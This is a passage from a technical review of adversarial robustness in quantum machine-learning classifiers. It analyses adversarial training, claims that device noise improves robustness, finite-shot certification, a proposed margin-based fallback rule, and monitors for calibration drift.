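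Mislabelled images are a further problem in the letter task. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues calculate the bound from the larger class probability, whether or not that label is correct. An image that the retrained classifier confidently mislabels would therefore have a high bound. The cluster result does not have this problem, because accuracy was 100% before and after retraining.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the attack changed the output for 200 samples per task. They converted each change into a score that is 0.5 if the output does not change and approaches zero if it moves a lot towards the wrong label. Retraining raised the average score from 0.009 to 0.330 for the letters and from 0.105 to 0.339 for the cluster states. They used the same score to compare quantum and classical networks.

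To explain the improvement, they expand the training loss for small perturbations. Training on adversarial examples adds a term proportional to the inner product of the perturbation and the loss gradient, so training favors classifiers whose gradients are less aligned with the perturbation. The measurements agree with this explanation. Samples whose gradients were less aligned with the perturbation were less sensitive to it, with correlations of 0.86 for the letters and 0.785 for the cluster states.

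An FGSM perturbation takes its signs from the gradient, so a newly computed one always points partly along the current gradient. The low alignment after retraining therefore suggests that the perturbations came from the original classifier. If so, the scores measure resistance to the old attack only. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a patch against known attacks. For the cluster states, the rise in the quick bound is stronger evidence because that bound does not depend on the attack.

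### Other processors

Guan and Ying list trapped ions, neutral atoms and photonic systems as platforms for future benchmarks. Jin, Dutta and colleagues had already run a smaller test with a single barium ion, reported in *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025). To tell handwritten 0s from 1s, their classifier used one qubit repeatedly to process small patches of an image and fed the measured results into a second layer.

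The attack was a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It starts from 200 random images and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones, favouring images that fool the classifier and resemble the original. On the ion, the classifier correctly labelled 92% of 100 ordinary images and 88% of the adversarial images. All the other accuracies in the paper's main table come from simulations, including some in rows labelled "quantum computer".

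Jin and colleagues also calculated certificates from the measured probabilities, using the hypothesis-testing bound. They certified 88 of the 100 ordinary images. The classifier had mislabelled five of the certified images (5.7%) and three of the 12 uncertified ones (25%), but with so few images, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The certificates don't cover changes to the pixels, because the data enter the circuit repeatedly and pass through an intermediate measurement.

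*Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* compares an image classifier's results on trapped ions and IBM's superconducting chips with ideal simulations. The hardware results deviated strongly from the simulations for borderline images that a classical version of the network misclassified and the quantum version classified correctly. Borderline images have the smallest margins, so a modest error in a simulated probability could invalidate their robustness certificates.

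## Whether device noise makes a classifier more robust

Using a single tool, Lin and colleagues found that adding noise lowered the Lipschitz constant K*, which they count as a gain in global robustness, but did not raise the robust accuracy of any classifier. Other papers also disagree about whether noise helps. Some prove guarantees that grow with the noise, and one hardware study attributes a 64-fold advantage over a classical network to noise, while simulated attacks have shown little benefit.

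Noise usually makes a classifier's outputs change less when the input changes, but this does not necessarily make the label harder to change. Much of the disagreement about whether noise improves robustness comes from confusing these two effects.

### One noisy readout qubit

In the earlier two-class example, an input gets its label with probability 0.8. If noise replaces the readout qubit with a completely random one in a quarter of the runs, a label that had probability P now has probability 0.75P + 0.125, because a random qubit gives each outcome half the time.

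| | No noise | Random readout qubit in 25% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.725 and 0.275 |
| Quick bound | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| Exact robustness radius | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| K* | 1 | 0.75 |
| Shots for a lead of three standard errors | 16 | 36 |

The new probability is above one half exactly when P is, so every input keeps its label, and the decision boundary and the exact radius stay the same. The quick bound falls because it depends only on the probabilities, and K* falls because every output now lies between 0.125 and 0.875.

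For noise of this kind, both of Lin and colleagues' conclusions are correct. K* measures how far the outputs can move, and robust accuracy depends on where the boundary is. But with the noise, reading the label takes about twice as many shots.

### The differential-privacy guarantee

Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) make the best-known argument for noise as a defence in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*. They consider depolarizing noise on the whole register, which replaces the state with a completely random one with probability p. Several such channels anywhere in the circuit act as a single channel, with 1 − p equal to the product of the individual values 1 − pᵢ.

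The proof uses differential privacy, a standard for protecting individual records in databases. Here it means that moving the input by a trace distance of at most T changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor R. For two labels, the argument has four steps:

1. The noise shrinks all differences between outputs by a factor of 1 − p, so a label's probability changes by at most (1 − p)T.
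2. The random state contributes p/2 to each label, so no label's probability is ever below p/2.
3. Dividing the largest change by the smallest probability gives R = 1 + 2(1 − p)T/p.
4. At worst, the top label's probability falls by a factor of R and the other label's rises by a factor of R. The label is therefore safe if q₁/q₂ > R², where q₁ and q₂ are the noisy probabilities.

Solving for T gives a safe trace distance of

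p/(2(1 − p)) · (√(q₁/q₂) − 1).

*Constructing Optimal Noise Channels for Enhanced Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Winderl, Franco and Lorenz, 2024) extends this argument to other channels. If a channel shrinks trace distances by a factor α and gives every outcome a probability of at least γ, then R = 1 + αT/γ.

In the 0.8/0.2 example, the noiseless classifier already has a guaranteed safe distance of 0.3, half the lead of its top label. With noise, the safe distance is 0.046 for p = 0.1, 0.104 for p = 0.25, 0.181 for p = 0.5 and 0.279 for p = 0.9, all below 0.3. Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that robustness improves with noise, and the review *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) repeats their argument.

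The privacy bound is in fact below the noise-free guarantee for every p. Let x = q₁ − q₂ be the noisy lead. It is at most 1 − p, so p is at most 1 − x, and the privacy bound is at most

(√(1 − x²) − (1 − x))/(2(1 − p)) < x/(2(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is half the noiseless lead. The privacy bound grows with noise only because the proof's estimate becomes tighter. The estimate is loose at low noise because Step 3 divides by the smallest probability that any input could have, which is then close to zero, instead of using the given input's own probabilities.

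Du and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated classifier for two species of iris. Without noise, the classifier gave one flower its label with probability 58.9%, which guarantees the label within a trace distance of 0.089. With noise at p = 0.5, the theorem guaranteed the label only within 0.02, and the label survived an attack of nominally that size. The attack lowered the noisy probability from 54.5% to 53.0%, which requires a trace distance of at least 0.03, so it was stronger than its nominal size.

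The paper also proves that depolarizing noise never changes a label if the probabilities are known exactly. This holds when each label has an equal share of the measurement outcomes. The result fails for the paper's second example, a kernel classifier that assigns label 0 only when every qubit reads 0. With three qubits, a completely random state gives that outcome one time in eight. If an input gives label 0 with probability 0.6, noise with p = 0.25 lowers this to 0.48 and changes the label.

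Du and colleagues estimate that the number of shots needed to read a label grows as 1/(1 − p)², regardless of the register's size. With p = 0.01 per layer, noise multiplies the number of shots by about 7.5 for 100 layers and about 23,000 for 500 layers. The growth rate is right, but the constant in their formula is too small. In the noiseless 0.8/0.2 example, the formula gives two shots for 95% confidence, but two shots produce a majority for the correct label only 64% of the time.

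### Smoothing with depolarizing noise

*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* treats depolarizing noise as a quantum version of randomized smoothing. The user deliberately adds noise to the input and then certifies the smoothed classifier. For a pure one-qubit input with noisy label probability q, the safe trace distance is

√(½ − √g/(1 − p)), with g = q(1 − q) − p(2 − p)/4.

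For q = 0.725, this gives 0.231 without noise and 0.316 with p = 0.25. The guarantee is larger with noise only because the comparison uses the same q in both cases. A classifier that reaches 0.725 with this much noise would reach 0.8 without it, and its noise-free guarantee would also be 0.316.

The same cancellation happens at other noise levels. Substituting q = (1 − p)p₁ + p/2, where p₁ is the noiseless probability, removes p from the formula and leaves the noise-free distance √(½ − √(p₁(1 − p₁))). The paper gives a separate formula for labels whose probability is close to the maximum the noise allows, and its result also never exceeds the noise-free distance.

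The smoothing bound is still much better than the privacy bound, which is 0.104 in this example. But classical smoothing needs noise to turn a deterministic output into probabilities, and a quantum classifier already outputs probabilities. The paper notes that its guarantee therefore works without smoothing.

### Random rotations

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, rotate each of the n input qubits about the X axis by a random angle. They give a safe trace distance of

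(√(q₁/q₂) − 1)tⁿ,

where t is a lower limit on the strength of the noise. The proof assumes that every label has a probability of at least tⁿ. When Winderl and colleagues derive this bound from their general theorem, they set α = 1, so the proof does not rely on the noise shrinking any distances.

Some classifiers do not have the assumed minimum probability. Rotations about the X axis leave the states (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 unchanged, so this noise does not affect a one-qubit classifier that separates them. For an input with a label probability of 99% and t = 0.1, the classification should be safe up to a trace distance of 0.895 according to the formula, but a state at a distance of 0.49 already reaches the decision boundary, so the theorem does not hold for all classifiers.

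Another problem is that the procedure draws the angles once and reuses them for all N runs of the circuit, which amounts to a fixed coherent error. If the circuit is otherwise noiseless, K* stays at 1 and the boundary can move. Huang and colleagues also set t = 0 in their experiments, which makes the certified distance zero. They report that the rotations had little effect on test accuracy, but they do not report any attacks.

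### Attacks on simulated noisy classifiers

In *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023) added depolarizing noise to simulated classifiers for seven tasks and attacked them with FGSM or PGD. Noise did not help the classifiers that distinguished four or ten digits. On the iris, breast cancer and diabetes tasks, it raised accuracy under large perturbations, but typically only once accuracy had fallen to around 50% or lower, which is no better than guessing for a two-class model. Winderl et al. doubt that the effect is useful.

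For two classes of photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, noise with p = 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 56% to 58% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 82.5% to 79%. The test set had 200 images, so the noisy classifier classified four more images correctly under attack and seven fewer without one. With p = 0.5, accuracy was 49% with or without an attack.

The noise that Du and colleagues analysed, depolarizing noise on the whole register, can't explain these losses. It would have left ordinary accuracy at 82.5%, because these simulations calculate the probabilities exactly. Winderl and colleagues define their noise for single qubits, and single-qubit noise can move the decision boundary when it acts inside a circuit.

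The certified distances also suggest that the simulated noise was much stronger than the value of p in the certificate formula implies. For telling apart two digits, the average distance fell from 0.024 at p = 0.1 to 0.0015 at p = 0.5, whereas under whole-register noise it should have risen to about 0.11. These experiments are good evidence that noise inside the circuit can harm a classifier, but they do not test Du and colleagues' theorem directly.

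### The 64-fold score on hardware

Zhang and colleagues compared their 20-qubit letter classifier with a classical network with 167 parameters and similar accuracy. Before adversarial training, the quantum classifier's robustness score was more than 64 times higher than the classical network's. They attribute this difference to noise on the processor.

The score exaggerates the difference between the two classifiers. For each input, the score is 1/(1 + e^S), where the sensitivity S is the change in the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)) divided by the size of the perturbation. The quantum classifier scored 0.0089, so the classical network must have scored about 0.00014. If all inputs had the same sensitivity, these scores would correspond to S values of about 4.7 and 8.9, which differ by less than a factor of two. The classical network also received smaller images, with 81 pixels (9 × 9) compared with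 the 169 that the quantum circuit encoded.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the classical network was too small by simulating noiseless quantum and classical models at ten matched sizes. Each model scored higher at five of the sizes, so the quantum model had no consistent advantage without noise.

They then argue that noise must explain the hardware result, because the noiseless scores are around 0.07 and the processor reached 0.33. But the processor reached 0.33 after adversarial training, and its score before that training, 0.0089, is lower than every noiseless score in the comparison. The classical network with 167 parameters scored 0.075 in these simulations, more than 500 times the value implied by the 64-fold claim. The attacks or their strengths may have differed between the two comparisons, in which case the simulated scores are weak evidence about how noise affects the processor.

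Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula for the effect of noise on sensitivity. Let z be the noiseless average of the Z measurement, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. They assume that the circuit scrambles the noise so thoroughly that it acts like depolarizing noise of strength ξ per layer. After l layers, the average shrinks to uz, with u = (1 − ξ)ˡ, and for small perturbations the sensitivity is multiplied by

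u(1 − z²)/(1 − u²z²).

This factor is below 1 for any noise level above zero. In the 0.8/0.2 example, z = 0.6 and u = 0.75, so the sensitivity falls by 40%. But uz always has the same sign as z, so in this model noise never changes a label, and every attack that fools the noiseless classifier also fools the noisy one.

Suppose an attack lowers the label's probability from 0.8 to 0.45. With the noise, the same attack lowers it from 0.725 to 0.4625. The noise reduces the change in log-odds from 1.59 to 1.12, which improves the score, but the attack succeeds in both cases.

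### Why weaker gradients are a poor defence

In the readout example, noise multiplies every gradient of the label probability by 0.75. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradients, so with exact gradients it produces the same adversarial examples as it would without noise. PGD with fixed steps also follows the same path.

Noise hinders an attacker who has to estimate gradients from measurements. If noise shrinks a gradient by a fraction p, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 1/(1 − p)² times as many shots, or about 1.8 times as many when p is 25%. The classifier's owner needs the same increase in shots for every input, even without an attacker.

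An attacker can also avoid the noise by calculating the attack on an ordinary computer, as Ren and colleagues did for their medical scans. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that noise has made a classifier safer. Machine-learning researchers call this problem gradient masking, a term Zhang and colleagues use for their own result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise makes the circuit less responsive to all changes, including those that distinguish the classes, and that enough noise would destroy accuracy. A better test would be to find adversarial examples without noise and then run them on the noisy device.

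### Noise that moves the boundary

Amplitude damping, in which a qubit loses energy and decays from |1⟩ to |0⟩, biases the measurement toward outcome 0. If a quarter of the |1⟩ states decay just before the measurement, the probability of outcome 1 falls from P to 0.75P. An input then needs P above two thirds to get label 1, so an input with P = 0.6 changes from label 1 to label 0.

The table gives the exact radius for two inputs that are equally far from the boundary without noise:

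| Input | No noise | Depolarizing, p = 0.25 | Amplitude damping, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0 with probability 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.223 |
| Outcome 1 with probability 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.023 |

Damping more than doubles the radius of one input and cuts the other's by more than three quarters. K* is 0.75 for both kinds of noise, so the shift cannot be detected from K*. A user who knows the damping rate can undo the shift by assigning label 1 whenever the measured probability of outcome 1 exceeds 0.375.

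Zhang and colleagues' formula omits this effect because they assume that a random circuit averages the bias to zero. But no gates remain to average out the bias from damping after the last gate or from their processor's unequal readout errors.

Noise earlier in the circuit can change the boundary in more complicated ways. The smoothing method of Saxena and colleagues, which adds noise at the encoding gates, suppresses rapid changes in the output more than slow ones. Suppose one label's lead over the other is ½ cos x + ½ cos 3x, where x is the data value. As x increases from 0, the label first changes at x = 0.79. Averaging over Gaussian noise in x with a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies the cos x term by 0.88 and the cos 3x term by 0.32, so the label first changes at x = 1.30 instead.

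The margin at x = 0 has really grown, although the input's lead has fallen from 1 to 0.60. But every input between 0.79 and 1.30 now has a different label. If the original labels there were correct, the change that increased the margin also reduced accuracy.

A designer can also choose the noise to suit the classifier. Winderl and colleagues (2024) use a semidefinite program to find the channel that gives the best ratio of label probabilities for a particular classifier and input. In small experiments, these channels gave higher accuracy under attack than depolarizing noise. A channel designed for one input can move the decision boundary away from that input, but this may bring the boundary closer to inputs with the other label, so a fair evaluation would also measure their robustness radii under the same channel.

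## Using verified margins to trigger a fallback at run time

A system that uses a quantum classifier could use the verified margin to decide whether to accept each label or pass the input to a fallback, such as another model or a person. The proofs behind the margin assume exact outcome probabilities, but a working system has to estimate them from a limited number of shots. It may also receive an input that someone has already altered.

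### Certifying with a limited number of shots

*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* gives a protocol for limited shots. The user chooses an error tolerance α and a number of shots N, and the protocol has three steps:

1. Run the circuit N times on fresh copies of the input and count the outcomes.
2. Take the most frequent outcome as the label and subtract √(ln(1/α)/(2N)) from its frequency. Call the result L.
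3. If L is above ½, calculate the radius as if L were the label's probability. Otherwise, abstain from certifying the input.

The subtraction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value. For an outcome chosen in advance, L exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α. If the label appears in 80% of shots and α is 0.001, the protocol gives these margins:

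| Shots | L | Margin (infidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.614 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.741 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.781 | 0.087 |
| 100,000 | 0.794 | 0.096 |
| Unlimited | 0.800 | 0.100 |

Guan and Ying instead suggest calculating the quick bound directly from the measured frequencies. This would give 0.1 for any number of shots and overstate the margin in about half of all runs.

The protocol uses the same shots to choose the label and to estimate its probability, which leaves a small gap in its guarantee. Dividing α by the number of labels closes the gap. With two labels and 1,000 shots, this lowers the margin only from 0.062 to 0.060. Hoeffding's inequality is also looser than necessary. An exact binomial lower limit for 800 successes in 1,000 shots is about 0.758, which gives a margin of 0.072.

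With more than two labels, the protocol can abstain unnecessarily. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, L never reaches ½ no matter how many shots the user takes, even though the quick bound for this input is positive (0.0076). A user could certify such inputs by combining a lower limit for the top label with an upper limit for the runner-up.

### A decision rule

No published quantum system appears to use a verified margin to decide when to switch to a fallback. The rule below is therefore a proposal that combines parts researchers have tested separately.

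Let ε be the largest infidelity that the system should tolerate between the intended input and the one it receives. For two labels, the margin exceeds ε exactly when the label's probability exceeds

p* = ½ + √(ε(1 − ε)).

The system then does the following:

1. Measure the label's frequency, and subtract and add the Hoeffding allowance to get a lower limit L and an upper limit U.
2. If L is above p*, return the label.
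3. If U is below p*, hand the input over, because more shots are unlikely to help.
4. Otherwise, take more shots. Hand the input over if it is still undecided when the shots or the time run out.

The number of shots depends mainly on how close the label's frequency is to p*. The table gives the number needed to accept a label at α = 0.001 if the frequency stays the same throughout:

| Frequency of the label | ε = 0.0001 (p* = 0.510) | ε = 0.01 (p* = 0.599) |
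|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 42 | 86 |
| 0.70 | 96 | 342 |
| 0.65 | 177 | 1,355 |
| 0.61 | 346 | about 31,300 |
| 0.55 | 2,159 | never |

For a frequency of 0.55 and ε = 0.01, the upper limit falls to 0.592 after 2,000 shots, so the system can then pass the input to the fallback.

The barium-ion experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole rule, although it did not include a fallback. A fallback that handled the 12 uncertified images would have received three of the eight images the classifier got wrong.

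### Setting the threshold

For accidental errors, ε can come from measurements of the apparatus. The preparation fidelity of 99.99% mentioned earlier gives ε = 0.0001 for one qubit. If 20 separately prepared qubits each have this fidelity, the total infidelity is about 0.002 and p* is 0.545. Noise inside the circuit does not belong in ε, because it already affects the measured frequencies.

For an attacker, ε is an assumption about how much they can change the data. In the earlier example with 256 features and shifts of up to 0.01 radians, ε is 0.0064 and p* is 0.58. The rule does not protect against changes to the data in a re-uploading circuit, where the data enter at several points.

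Statisticians set such a threshold differently, using a method that *Bug or Noise?* traces to Chow, who worked out the best trade-off between wrong answers and refusals. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal, the classifier should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. A quantum classifier's outcome frequencies do not directly give this chance. Among inputs for which one label appears in 80% of shots, that label may be correct for nearly all of them or for only half.

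A developer can measure the trade-off by recording the error rate and the coverage (the share of inputs the system classifies) on labelled test data at several thresholds. For comparison, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) added a confidence threshold to a trained neural network, which then classified almost 60% of ImageNet images. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions for about 2% of the images it classified.

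### False triggers, repeated tests and delay

A false trigger occurs when the system sends a robust input to the fallback. This can happen when the system takes too few shots. For example, an input with a label probability of 65% has a margin of 0.023, but at ε = 0.01 the system would accept it only about 29% of the time after 1,000 shots, compared with 97% after 3,000. Device noise can also cause false triggers by shrinking the measured margin without moving the decision boundary.

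VeriQR's quick figures predict the share of correctly classified inputs that the rule would hand over to the fallback if the probabilities were known exactly. That share is 9.4% for the noiseless clothing classifier at ε = 0.001 and 87% for the 4-qubit spin-chain classifier at ε = 0.1.

Errors in the other direction, where the lower limit is above the true probability, accumulate over many inputs. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 inputs, there would be up to ten such errors on average. Dividing a total tolerance among all inputs prevents this accumulation. The number of shots grows only with ln(1/α), so spreading a total of 0.001 over a million inputs takes about three times as many shots per input as using α = 0.001 for each.

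Step 4 of the rule also increases the risk, because each new look at the data is another chance for a lucky result. A system that checks at most four times can use α/4 for each check. In the 0.8 example with 1,000 shots, this lowers the margin from 0.062 to 0.059.

Continuous monitors have the same problem with false alarms. *QML-PipeGuard* (Yeniaras, 2026) describes a monitor for cloud quantum processors that limits the false-alarm rate to 5% per round. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64%. Yeniaras recommends dividing the total false-alarm tolerance by the number of rounds to set the limit for each round.

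At 100 microseconds per shot, the time Li and colleagues assumed, 1,000 shots take a tenth of a second and 31,300 take about three seconds. Cloud access can be slower. Yeniaras's test ran 31,920 shots on an IBM processor in 30.7 seconds, and the processor was busy for about half of that time.

### What the margin implies about the clean input

At run time, the system measures the input it receives, which may differ from the intended one. The hypothesis-testing paper covers this case with a second protocol. Suppose the infidelity between the received state ρ and the clean state σ is below ε. If the margin around ρ is at least ε, then σ lies inside it and gets the same label. Infidelity is symmetric, so the system doesn't need access to σ.

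This guarantee concerns the label that the classifier would have given the clean input, which may be wrong. It also holds only if the change to the input is no larger than ε. If the change is larger, the system may accept a label that the attacker caused.

The fallback would catch some attacks on the one-qubit classifier from the first section and miss others. The FGSM attack described earlier moved the centre of category a from t = 1 to t = 1.1, where label b has a probability of 50.6%. The margin is 0.00004, so a system with ε = 0.0001 would hand the input over to the fallback. If the attacker moves the input to t = 1.11 instead, label b reaches 51.1% and the margin rises to 0.00013. This exceeds ε, so with enough shots the system would accept the wrong label.

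We can calculate how large an attack must be to pass. Infidelities do not add up along a path, but the angles arcsin √(infidelity) obey the triangle inequality. An attack has to leave the region where the clean input's label is guaranteed and then go far enough into the other class to have a margin of ε there. If the clean input has a robustness radius r, the attack therefore needs an infidelity of at least

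sin²(arcsin √r + arcsin √ε).

For r = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this value is 0.168. Raising ε to 0.1 increases it to 0.36, but the system then sends every input with a label probability below 80% to the fallback.

An attacker who can make larger changes can place the input deep in the wrong class, where its margin is large. The attacker could even replace the input with a typical example of the other class, and checking the margin would not detect the substitution. The rule therefore works best against small attacks that barely move the input across the boundary.

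### Margin-based abstention in classical machine learning

Neural-network researchers have already tested a similar rule. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained a classifier on adversarial examples and made it abstain whenever an input was within a distance γ of the decision boundary. They proved two results about the trade-off:

- The share of unaltered inputs that the system mislabels or refuses equals the share that are misclassified or within γ of the boundary.
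- For attacks of size ε, the share of inputs for which an attacker can cause an accepted error is at most the share that are misclassified or within ε − γ of the boundary.

When γ equals ε, the second limit is the classifier's ordinary error rate, and an attacker cannot turn a correct label into a wrong one that is accepted. The quantum rule gives the same guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Laidlaw and Feizi used attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range:

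| Abstention distance γ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accepted errors possible under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

At the largest γ, the last figure is below the 22.9% limit, as the theorem requires, but the system also rejects nearly half of ordinary images.

Calculating the exact distance to the boundary is usually infeasible for a neural network, so Laidlaw and Feizi attacked each input at run time and abstained if the attack succeeded. The quick bound needs no search and gives a proven lower limit on that distance, which a failed attack does not.

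Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network to learn when to abstain. One version labelled 64.4% of ordinary images correctly and 1.3% wrongly, and attacks could make it mislabel 28.2% of images without abstaining. It did better on all three measures than the margin rule with γ = 4/255. A fixed margin is therefore not necessarily the best trigger, although it is easier to analyse.

### The Simplex architecture

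Control engineers have used run-time fallbacks since the 1990s. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance but untrusted controller runs a machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the machine nears an unsafe state. The architecture's original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, applied the Simplex architecture to a neural network that balances an inverted pendulum. Their monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. An index below 1 means the trusted controller should be able to recover the pendulum. The monitor switches to that controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network only after the index falls below 0.1. Without this lower threshold, the system could alternate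 rapidly between the two controllers.

The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks whether the neural network has missed a deadline. Calculating the index takes less than half a microsecond. The network's answers arrived in 0.3 to 3.98 milliseconds, within the 4-millisecond control period. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the monitor switched to the trusted controller.

A quantum classifier could not meet this deadline. At 100 microseconds per shot, it could run only 40 shots in 4 milliseconds. For a label that appears in 80% of them, L is 0.506 at α = 0.001, which is too low even for ε = 0.0001. For slower tasks, a quantum system could still check the deadline and use the fallback when an answer is late.

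The stricter threshold for switching back suits decisions about the whole processor. After a failed calibration check, for example, the system could keep using the fallback until the processor passes a stricter check. The threshold makes little sense for unrelated images, because each one needs its own decision.

Simplex also guarantees that it switches while the fallback can still work, because its safe region consists of states from which the trusted controller can recover. The quantum rule lacks this guarantee because a quantum margin doesn't indicate whether the fallback will label the input correctly.

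### Detecting calibration drift

A measured margin certifies the classifier as it behaves now, which may differ from the trained version. Suppose the gate in the one-qubit example drifts and rotates the qubit 0.3 radians too far. The centre of category a then gets label b with a probability of 60.6% and a margin of 0.011. A system with ε = 0.01 would accept this wrong label. Detecting such drift requires a separate check on inputs whose correct outcome frequencies are known.

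*Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (Yousuf and Sofi, 2026) describes such a check for software testing. It runs a trusted version of a program several times on the same processor, measures how much the outcome frequencies vary, and sets the alarm threshold using the variation expected from a finite number of shots. In simulations with a target false-rejection rate of 0.1%, the method wrongly rejected 0.11% of correct runs, while fixed thresholds rejected 36% to 74%. The method approximately met its target when there were at least 16 shots per observed outcome.

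Drift can still make the threshold out of date. Over 26 hours on an IBM Heron processor, drift caused false alarms in 27.4% of runs. A two-run check before each batch, used to decide when to recalibrate, reduced the false alarm rate to 1.8% among the runs it protected. A quantum classifier could use the same kind of check on a few reference inputs.

Yeniaras's QML-PipeGuard checks whether a cloud provider is secretly running a different circuit, but the same measurements also detect drift. It feeds reference inputs into the circuit, measures the averages of X, Y and Z on every output qubit, and halts if any average differs from its reference value by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance must be larger than normal drift but smaller than δ/√3, where δ is the smallest change in a single qubit's output that the user wants to detect (measured as twice the trace distance). The upper limit is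 δ/√3 rather than δ because a change of size δ may be spread evenly over the three averages.

In a two-qubit test on an IBM Heron processor, normal variation within one job reached 0.067 and δ was 0.5, so the tolerance had to lie between 0.067 and 0.289. Yeniaras chose 0.15. Adding a gate to each qubit shifted one average by 0.489, and the monitor halted. The added gates did not change the ordinary 0/1 readout, so they would not have changed a classifier's labels or margins. QML-PipeGuard therefore detects changes in the circuit, including some that do not affect classification.

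The shot budget matters for this monitor too. Yeniaras used 13,680 shots per round. In simulations with 20 trials per setting, this budget produced no false alarms, while a tenth of it produced false alarms in 15% of trials and a hundredth produced them in every trial.

Drift over longer periods is a more serious problem. In two jobs run 31 minutes apart, the averages for the unaltered circuit differed by up to 0.27, well above the tolerance. Part of the difference may come from the software assigning the circuit to different physical qubits. Yeniaras recommends keeping this assignment fixed and recalibrating the tolerance for each deployment.

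*Qiboml* (2025) describes a software library for quantum machine learning that has a similar check for training. One component measures readout and gate quality at chosen intervals and can stop the training or trigger recalibration.

Another approach adjusts the system's outputs as the noise changes. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It chooses the set's size from past errors, so this guarantee can fail if the noise has changed since calibration. Spencer, Nicholls and Caprio (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, enlarge the set after each miss and shrink it after each success. They prove that the average success rate approaches the target under any pattern of hardware noise, and their method reached the target on an IBM processor.

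A prediction set with more than one label would be a natural trigger for a fallback. However, the method needs the correct labels soon after it makes its predictions, and its guarantee holds on average over time. The method does not determine how much a particular input can change before its predicted label changes.

### Monitors for individual predictions

Several other monitors assess single predictions or small groups of them, but none measures a verified margin. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) compares a classifier's outputs for correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs, using trace distance, fidelity and two related measures, and flags outputs that exceed a threshold. The abstract presents this as a way to detect drift in the data, but the method does not track changes in the classifier's inputs.

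The evidence for Q-SafeML is weak. Dunn and colleagues used a simulator to compare the measures with accuracy on four datasets. The two best measures had correlations of 0.54 and 0.48, neither statistically significant. The classifiers were also poor, with accuracies between 14% and 53%.

In *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*, Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2025) look for inputs on which equally good models would disagree. Training often leaves some combinations of circuit settings almost undetermined, because changing them barely affects performance on the training data. Their score measures how much changing these combinations affects the prediction for a new input. If the effect is large, the training data provide little support for that prediction.

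In a test on two species of iris, the score correlated at 0.86 with the actual disagreement among 20 separately trained circuits. It also rose as the researchers rotated images of clothing further from their usual orientation, and it tolerated moderate shot noise. All these tests were simulations with at most seven qubits.

This score could complement a margin. An unfamiliar input may lie far from the decision boundary, and so have a large margin, even though the classifier has learned nothing about such inputs. A familiar input can also lie close to the boundary. Calculating the score on a processor would add to the delay because the parameter-shift rule needs two extra circuits for each trained angle.

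Two systems switch or stop at run time, but they use estimated confidence rather than verified margins. *QMon* (2025) describes an earlier system, QuEST, which compares a circuit's measured outcomes with a reference distribution and can stop the computation when its confidence estimate falls too low.

The other, by Rehman, Innan and Shafique (2026), in *QSTAR*, uses a quantum circuit as the fallback for a classical image classifier. If the classical model gives its best label a probability below 0.70, the system passes the image to a simulated 8-qubit circuit. On images of clothing, the system used the fallback 36% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 80.0% for a similar system with a classical fallback. A simple classical model with no fallback reached 80.8%, so the benefit of switching was small.

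The quantum fallback correctly labelled only 60% of the images it received. Inputs that are difficult for one model are often difficult for others, and attacks can transfer between quantum and classical models. A developer would therefore need to test a fallback on the inputs that the margin rule sends to it, including adversarial ones.
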